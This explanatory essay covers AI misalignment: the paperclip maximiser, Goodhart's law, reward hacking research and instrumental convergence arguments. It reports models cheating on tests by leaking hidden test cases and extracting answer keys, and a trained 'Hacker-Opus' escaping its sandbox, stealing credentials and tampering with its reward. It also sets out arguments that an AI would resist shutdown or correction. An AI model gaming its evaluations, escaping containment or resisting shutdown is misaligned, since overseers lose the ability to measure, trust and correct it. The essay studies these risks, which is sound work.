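Bostrom introduced the paperclip example while arguing that an AI need not have human motives. He wrote that people rarely make willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have no wish to revolt and hold serving humanity as its highest goal. It could equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. The example was therefore first used to argue against assuming that machines would behave as they do in revolt stories. It relies on what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

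Bostrom returned to the paperclip example when discussing risks. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a serious mistake in designing an AI's goals, and the AI might then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also described a subtler failure, in which the AI creates a world that seems desirable in advance but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

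Bostrom thought that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help protect humanity from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. Later readers might expect him to have opposed building it, or at least to have advised waiting.

Paperclips suited the argument because they are dull. LessWrong's entry explains that hardly anybody would really give an AI this goal, and that it arouses much less emotion than curing cancer or winning a war. The mathematical version is just as plain. In LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, a separate entry that Yudkowsky helped to write, the agent always takes the action that it expects to produce the highest value of

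$$U = \sum_i t_i$$

where $t_i$ is the number of seconds for which paperclip $i$ exists. The formula contains no term for people, and no total at which the job is finished. Calling the agent a psychopath would be a mistake, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, because the word implies a departure from human norms, which never applied to it.

Bostrom developed the example in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he distinguished several ways an AI's goal could lead to catastrophe. In one, which he called perverse instantiation, the AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. If its goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its designers forbid it to touch the muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If its goal is to make people happy, it might implant electrodes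 in their pleasure centres.

Bostrom also answered the objection that a superintelligent machine would surely know what its programmers meant. He wrote that the machine might well know this, but that its final goal is to make people happy, which is different from doing what the programmers meant.

Bostrom's other term, infrastructure profusion, applies when an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and so prevents humanity from having a worthwhile future. His examples include Minsky's proof and the paperclip maximiser. In the 2014 version of the paperclip example, the AI manages a factory, a detail absent from the 2003 version.

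The paperclip maximiser makes good paperclips, and the trouble is how much it uses to make them. It does not have to misinterpret anything. The Midas story is closer to perverse instantiation, because even the first piece of golden bread is not what he had in mind. The sorcerer's apprentice does want the first few buckets of water, so his broom is more like the paperclip maximiser.

Bostrom argued that limiting the goal to a set number of paperclips, say a million, might not help. The AI could never be completely certain that it had made a million, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. If it cared only about the probability of having succeeded, it would always have a reason to make spare paperclips or build more equipment to check the count. Programmers could tell it to stop at 95 per cent certainty, but it might still choose a drastic way to get there, because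 the goal gives it no reason to prefer a modest one.

The argument depends on the AI pursuing every possible gain, even a fraction of a per cent, which no human factory manager would do. Bostrom was describing an idealised agent, and has stressed that he doesn't expect this exact scenario.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky said in a 2018 tweet that he had meant an AI whose training has failed so completely that its goal seems to have been chosen at random. The most efficient way to satisfy this goal happens to be making tiny molecular structures that look something like paperclips, though nobody asked for them and they could not hold paper together. In most retellings, somebody instead tells the AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well.

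LessWrong changed its terminology to match, renaming its main entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A historical note in the entry explains the difference in terms of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment fails when people give an AI the wrong goal, and inner alignment fails when they train it towards one goal and it ends up with another. Goal misgeneralisation is an example of an inner alignment failure, though usually a much milder one than the squiggles.

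| | Factory version | Squiggle version |
|---|---|---|
| What people ask for | As many paperclips as possible | Something else, such as human happiness |
| What the AI comes to value | As many paperclips as possible | Tiny molecular shapes that nobody wanted |
| Type of failure | Outer: people chose a bad goal | Inner: training produced a different goal |
| Would a better-chosen goal prevent it? | Yes, if people could find one | No, because the AI might not learn that goal either |

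Hibbard's critics had raised both objections to his use of smiles as a goal. Human faces permanently wired to smile would be an outer failure, because the AI would be pursuing exactly the smiles it was supposed to. Molecular smileys would be an inner failure, at least if the programmers meant real smiles.

Yudkowsky's account of what he meant is plausible, since he was already writing about tiny mannequins in May 2003. But the other version isn't a misreading, because his message in March didn't explain what he meant. Bostrom's 2003 paper fits neither version perfectly. He describes a mistake in designing the goal system, which sounds like an outer failure, but he doesn't say that anyone ordered paperclips.

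The squiggle version is a worse story because nobody in it says anything foolish, and the AI's goal comes from a training process that is hard to picture. A listener to the factory version can imagine giving the fatal order and can see the moral. The squiggle version also doesn't quite count as a narrow-goal story, because the AI isn't carrying out the task it was given. Wording the task carefully, which is the traditional lesson of stories about wishes, would not prevent the disaster.

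### Playing the maximiser

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, then director of New York University's Game Center, released a browser game called *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is the AI. The game begins with a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price, buys wire, and then buys machines that press the button automatically. People give the AI more processors and memory as they come to trust it, and it can earn extra trust by curing cancer or baldness.

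It then releases a fleet of hypnotic drones. The controls for price and public demand disappear from the screen because there are no longer any customers. The player starts converting the planet's matter into wire, and later self-copying probes spread through space until the whole universe has been turned into paperclips.

The game explains well how a goal can crowd out everything else. Players can get rid of humanity without disliking it, because they want more paperclips and the drones are the next item on the list. It is easy to pay more attention to the new buttons than to people's disappearance. The cure for cancer is also a useful example, since the player provides it to get more processors.

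*Universal Paperclips* is less useful for understanding how an AI might come to have such a goal, because the player starts with it. The game comes closest to Yudkowsky's version near the end, when some of the probes drift from their original purpose and go to war with the rest. The game also can't show that any of this is likely, because Lantz had to make the universe conquerable so that players could finish it.

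### Is the maximiser a corporation?

Two science fiction writers offered another reading in December 2017. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, began with Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought an AI that pursues a single goal regardless of the damage sounded very much like a technology company. He believed Silicon Valley had tried to imagine a superintelligence and had ended up describing unrestrained capitalism. He argued that the AI and the companies both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing.

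Charles Stross made a similar case in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He described corporations as very old, slow AIs that already pursue money much as the maximiser pursues paperclips, and that often escape regulation.

The comparison with corporations is good, though limited. Profit is a measurable stand-in for being useful to people, but a company can also increase it by polluting a river. Chiang may also be right about why the story appealed to technology executives. His argument is weaker as an explanation of where the idea came from, because Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not running technology companies.

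Even if the idea had come from watching companies, its origin would not show what a superintelligent machine would do. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with an essay called "Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers". Bostrom had already explained in 2003 that corporations don't meet his definition of a superintelligence, because although they can do things no individual can, they are too loosely integrated to count as a single intellect and are worse than individual people at many tasks. A company's employees can also refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. If organisations can do great damage pursuing a numerical target even with people in them who might object, there is more reason to worry about a machine that has no such people.

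A commenter on *Magical Categories* combined the two worries, and thought that the first powerful AIs were much more likely to maximise the value of the company that built them than to maximise human happiness.

### A phrase for the press

LessWrong's users often call the maximiser Clippy, after the former animated paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office. Journalists now use the paperclips as a standard example of an AI disaster. On 23 September 2026, the Associated Press published a guide to such scenarios, which ABC News carried as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Its opening sentence lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war, and an AI that might "transform all of Earth into paper clip factories, as one thought experiment goes".

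The wording is close to Bostrom's from 2003, but it leaves out the programmers' mistake and the arbitrary goal, so a reader who doesn't know the thought experiment can't tell why a machine would cause such a strange outcome. The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from the AI company Anthropic, on how difficult it is to convey specific ways AI might end humanity. The paperclip example has the advantage that it can be described in half a sentence.

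## How does pursuing a stand-in for the real goal go wrong?

The paperclip maximiser already has a terrible goal when its story begins. The technical argument has to show how a real AI system could acquire a bad goal, and it starts with the ordinary way companies train their models.

A company that wants to train a helpful chatbot has to give the training program a number to increase. So the company asks people to compare pairs of answers, and trains a second AI, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. It then uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. People could not judge every answer the chatbot produces during training, but the reward model can score them at little expense. The score is a proxy objective, a stand-in for helpfulness. *The State of Reward Hacking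 in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, gives other examples: developers use benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, and automated tests as a proxy for working code.

A small flaw in a proxy can have odd results. In early 2026, several versions of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that didn't, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on those models' answers, which made the habit worse.

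Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what people wanted. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game scored well by driving in circles and collecting power-ups, but never finished the race.

### Why more optimisation makes it worse

Suppose that a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus a random error. If a chatbot writes two answers and the company keeps the one with the higher score, it will usually keep the better one. If the chatbot writes a thousand, the winner will probably be a good answer with a large error in its favour, so its score will exaggerate how good it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this. If the quality $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected quality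 of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, half of any apparent improvement is real on average, so an answer that scores four points above the mean is expected to be only two points better.

In this simple case a higher score still means a better answer, so optimisation disappoints people but doesn't harm them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors have a long tail, meaning that enormous ones are rare but still common enough to affect the result, optimising the proxy further can stop helping or even reduce what people wanted.

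Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The more popular version says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in Hanoi under French rule. The authorities paid a bounty for each rat's tail, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed and supply more tails.

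In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It matches the goal only imperfectly | A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets some tall players who aren't very good |
| Extremal | The match breaks down outside the usual range | Longer answers were better in the training data, so a chatbot writes enormously long ones |
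| Causal | The proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative |
| Adversarial | Somebody games the proxy on purpose | The rat catchers of Hanoi |

One proxy can fail in several of these ways, as the two examples about length suggest. The regressional kind is the mildest, and statisticians know how to correct for it. The extremal kind is harder to predict, because the proxy may seem to work until the system leaves the range in which anyone has checked it.

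### An example with numbers

Gao and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the real quality of a model's answers changes as the model is optimised harder for a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to compare about 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the results. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

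One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. They measured the distance $d$ between the original model and the optimised one as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n this gives $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4. The true reward, meaning the score from the gold model, closely followed the curve

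$$R(d) = d(a - bd)$$

where $a$ reflects how much real improvement the optimisation brings at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. The starting model has a true reward of zero. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | Calculation | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 × 0.2 | 1.6 |
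| 10 | 10 × 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 × (−0.2) | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at $d = 5$, which is $a/2b$. By $d = 10$ all the improvement is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than it was before optimisation. But the proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would see steady progress and have no reason to stop at $d = 5$.

These values of $a$ and $b$ are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach $d = 5$, but the experiment went up to only 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. The researchers chose the formula using results from at most 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the rest of the curve well. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula, $d(a - b\log d)$.

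Larger reward models were better proxies and had a smaller $b$. Halving $b$ in the example would move the peak to $d = 10$ and double its height. A larger language model did not over-optimise any more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They attributed the fall in true reward mainly to the extremal variant, because simple regressional errors would have slowed the improvement without reversing it.

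The experiment used GPT-3-generation models, which the researchers considered too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. The gold model also stood in for people, so the experiment left out any difference between the answers people choose and what they really want.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula still fitted well, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and his colleagues varied the amount of preference data but never found a law for its effect. Such a law would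 tell developers how much further they could safely optimise if they paid for more human judgements.

### Is any proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They consider a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

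$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, there is some change of behaviour that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the robot's owner. If the owner rewards the robot only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but it can never score higher by doing work that is worth less to the owner overall.

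That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic only when a coin lands heads. On average, it earns half a point from the proxy and does half a point's worth of real cleaning. A second robot always cleans the kitchen, which earns nothing from the proxy but is worth a full point of real cleaning. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, although the owner is better off with the second.

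Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, a useful and unhackable proxy exists, subject to a technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added when it corrected the theorem.

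The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, whether or not training would ever move a system from one to the other. Nearly every school exam is hackable by this standard, yet many exams are still useful. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which compares a system with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The system is reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. This is closer to what people usually mean when they complain about a bad target.

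### Leaving something out

The paperclip maximiser's formula has no term for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020 that opens with King Midas, ask what happens in general when an objective omits something people value. In their model a person cares about several features of the world, and a robot pursues a proxy that mentions only some of them. They prove that, however low a level of well-being one picks, the robot will eventually push the person below it. The theorem needs several assumptions:

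- The person always prefers more of each feature, and the features compete for limited resources.
- Any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with what it costs.
- At least one omitted feature can fall very far.
- The robot keeps going until it has pushed the proxy as high as it can go, and nobody changes the proxy on the way.

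One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is very hard to measure, so they reward the system for revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, because the system can improve these two with little loss of diversity or well-being. It then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices more and more of both. Rewarding a different pair of the four features doesn't prevent this.

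The last assumption is the easiest to question, since companies change their targets all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the conclusion changes if the robot leaves the unmentioned features as they are, although this is hard to guarantee for a long list of features that nobody has written down. It also changes if the person regularly updates the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. Wiener had proposed much the same thing for machine translation, with an expert working alongside the machine and correcting it. Updating the proxy also works only if the robot allows it.

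### When the measure was right

A system can also learn the wrong goal when it is trained on a good measure. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the standard demonstration uses a simple video game called CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

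"Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one was intended. Yudkowsky's example of the three smiles has the same structure. Unlike in an ordinary breakdown, the agent also keeps its abilities. A confused agent would probably have fallen into a pit, but this one skillfully reached the wrong place.

More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the researchers knew which feature to vary. With a more complicated goal, developers may not know what their training examples have in common.

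The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Rogero describes a system that learned to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken them, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but the system seems to have learned the wrong rule from correct labels, much like the agent in CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur together, if developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

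### Reward hacking in current models

The early examples were mostly accidents, in which a simple program stumbled on a behaviour that scored well. Language models can now find exploits that take several steps, and they often write down what they are doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, reported in June 2025 that the most capable models of the time were reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a table from the report that shows how often a model cheated on the same task when given different instructions. It cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, and just as often when METR added a request not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95 per cent of runs. The figure was 70 per cent when METR told the model not to reward hack, and the same when METR told it that the work would help researchers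 fight Alzheimer's disease. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences may be noise, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

A year later, cheating had become a problem for measuring what models can do. METR (2026) tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. On some tasks the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

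| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its tests are a proxy for ability, and a model that can get around them makes the proxy less useful, including for judging how dangerous the model is. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR said this didn't change its conclusions.

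It isn't clear that more capable models always cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they cheated less. MIRI campaigns on the danger of AI, so it has a position to defend, but the review reports these mixed results plainly. The evidence that cheating is becoming more elaborate looks stronger than the evidence for any trend in how often it happens. One example of elaborate cheating is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models were apparently trying to cheat on a test.

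In November 2025, Anthropic studied whether learning to cheat on programming tasks affects how a model behaves elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the study as following models from pretraining through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where some of them discovered reward hacks. The models that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated situations. According to Rogero, rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research rose drastically. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it might have thought the problem was solved.

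Anthropic had more success with what it calls inoculation prompting, which involves telling models during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks under those instructions is doing what it has permission to do, and the habit seems to spread less to other behaviour. Nobody understands very well why this works, later research has found gaps in it, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, have since found some of the same wider misbehaviour outside a company's production training, which makes it less likely that the misbehaviour was peculiar to Anthropic's systems.

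In 2026 Anthropic trained a large model on many tasks that it knew to be vulnerable to reward hacks. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in simulated tests the model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other computer systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to advise on building biological weapons. Anthropic regards the experiment as a plausible picture of what could have happened in its normal training without its efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking. The experiment shows how badly such training can turn out, but not how often, because Anthropic chose the vulnerable tasks deliberately and the attacks took place in simulations.

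OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. This is more general than learning a particular trick, because the model can work out a new trick for each new grader. Partly trained versions of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about their graders without special prompting. OpenAI deliberately leaves open whether such a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The difference would matter a great deal in a very capable system, but it's hard to detect from behaviour alone because both kinds of model would try to please the grader.

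### From a bad target to a catastrophe

Most reward hacking so far has done little damage. A boat going in circles harms nobody, and a program that passes its tests without working usually wastes a few hours. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce found high rates of both, but rated just under 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe. Imperfect proxies are also often worth pursuing for a while, as the first half of the curve in the numerical example shows.

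A wrong goal would lead to catastrophe only under three further conditions. First, the system would need enough ability to change the world on a large scale, which METR thinks current models lack. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capabilities because it thinks limited ability currently does more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. Second, the goal would have to be one whose pursuit leads to large-scale harm. An agent that always runs to the right, for example, has a wrong goal but no reason to take over a power station. Third, people would have to fail to notice the problem in time, or be unable to correct the system when they did.

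*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law as a separate hypothesis. It notes that earlier work on the law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, doesn't address which models would be informative for investigating that hypothesis. A theorem about a robot that drives some feature left out of its goal towards its minimum doesn't establish whether human survival is one of the features at risk. People who expect a catastrophe usually argue that it is by appealing to the thesis of instrumental convergence.

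## Why might very different goals lead to the same dangerous steps?

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that nearly every goal would lead a capable system to take the same dangerous steps, such as resisting shutdown and gathering resources. If this is true, a wrong goal is much more worrying, because many different mistakes by developers would lead to the same behavior. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012 and combined it with the orthogonality thesis.

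### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. His favourite example is a robot that plays chess. He assumes only that the robot has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it runs on neural networks or on anything else. The transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), goes through the argument in roughly this order:

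1. A better algorithm would help the robot in every future game, so it has a reason to improve its own software. A change that accidentally altered its goal would do lasting damage, so it also has a reason to study itself carefully first.
2. To tell a good change from a bad one, it needs a precise statement of its goal. If it plays both chess and draughts, it has to know how much each is worth. Omohundro expects it to end up with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and to choose whatever has the highest expected number.
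3. It has a reason to protect that function. If an arsonist reprogrammed a book-loving machine to burn books, the machine would spend its future working against everything it had valued.
4. A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off.
5. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors.

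Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He therefore allows that a safe chess robot is possible, but thinks it would take careful design. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that some people stood up at his lectures, red in the face with anger at the idea, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the point about shutdown to his friends.

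The step to a utility function is the most doubtful. Omohundro supports it with a theorem from economics, which says that others can exploit an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. A self-improving machine would supposedly remove every such weakness, even those nobody had exploited yet. But a slightly inconsistent agent loses little if it never meets anyone who would exploit it, and fixing the inconsistency takes effort. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent beliefs, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney is sceptical that training or competition must produce perfect maximisers. A machine with inconsistent preferences could still have a reason to avoid shutdown, though it might not pursue every tiny gain as the paperclip maximiser does.

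### Bostrom's two theses

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A planning method that finds good ways to cure a disease could also find good ways to count grains of sand, so skill at planning doesn't determine the goal.

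Bostrom gives several reasons why a very intelligent agent might not act morally even if it discovered what is morally right. David Hume may have been right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If Hume was wrong, an agent might still have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. And even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, an agent could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

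Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably have a strange goal.

Bostrom makes a separate claim about likelihood, that a simple goal such as calculating the digits of pi would be easier to build than human-like values. The claim looks weaker than it did in 2012, because language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text. Bostrom's supporters can reply, as Yudkowsky did to Hibbard, that a machine may understand what people value without pursuing it.

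If instrumental convergence holds, we can partly predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Bostrom lists five means that he argues would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He argues that an intelligent agent is likely to notice this, and so is likely to pursue those means unless it has a stronger reason not to.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
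|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | The goal doesn't reach into the future, or a copy could do the work |
| Keeping its final goals | An agent whose goals change will stop working towards its present ones | Others will make deals with it only if it adopts a goal they can trust |
| Becoming more intelligent | Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions | It can get reliable advice, or the improvement costs too much |
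| Better technology | It can make more of what it values from the same materials | The technology costs too much, or could threaten the agent's own stability |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost anything | Getting them is expensive, or competitors already have them |

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would rarely run out of uses for more resources. Even one that cared only about its home planet could use distant stars to power computers that plan the best use of the planet, or to build better defences around it. This would be worthwhile once self-copying space probes could gather those resources with very little effort. He admits that competition between several powerful agents would complicate this in ways people don't yet understand.

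He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Many people file a tax return every year to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. Even Omohundro blurs this distinction when he compares his robot, in the same talk, to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which makes it sound more like a villain than his argument requires.

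An agent's reasons for behaving well can also be instrumental. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as that helps it calculate more digits. Bostrom writes that if it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". A long record of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the machine has a good goal.

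The thesis therefore gives a reason why pursuing an ordinary goal might do large-scale harm and why people might be unable to correct the mistake, which are two of the conditions for a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people discover that an AI isn't doing what they intended and try to shut it down or change its goals. The AI resists because either would prevent it from achieving the goals it has.

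### An example with four outcomes

Suppose people can switch an agent off, and being switched off leads to outcome $O$. If the agent stays on, it can choose among outcomes $A$, $B$ and $C$. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we assign each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to be the best. Staying on is best if the winner is $A$, $B$ or $C$, which happens in three cases out of four. With $n$ outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the probability is

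$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

so an agent with 99 choices would do better by staying on 99 per cent of the time. Nothing in the calculation mentions survival. The agent is usually better off staying on because switching off leaves it with one outcome, and one particular outcome is seldom the best of many.

Turner, Smith and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. The world has a finite number of states, the agent's actions move the world from one state to another, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns as much total reward as possible.

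They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the example, the state of being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value. The state from which the agent can choose $A$, $B$ or $C$ has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such values.

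The theorems don't need the values to be random. Suppose that a particular agent values $O$ at 10, $A$ at 5, $B$ at 2 and $C$ at 1, and would therefore be happy to be switched off. There are 24 ways of distributing these four numbers among the four outcomes. In six of them the 10 goes to $O$, and in the other 18 it goes to an outcome that requires the agent to stay on. The same count holds for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the possibilities open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, then at least as many of the redistributed reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. (The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the same states by some other route.)

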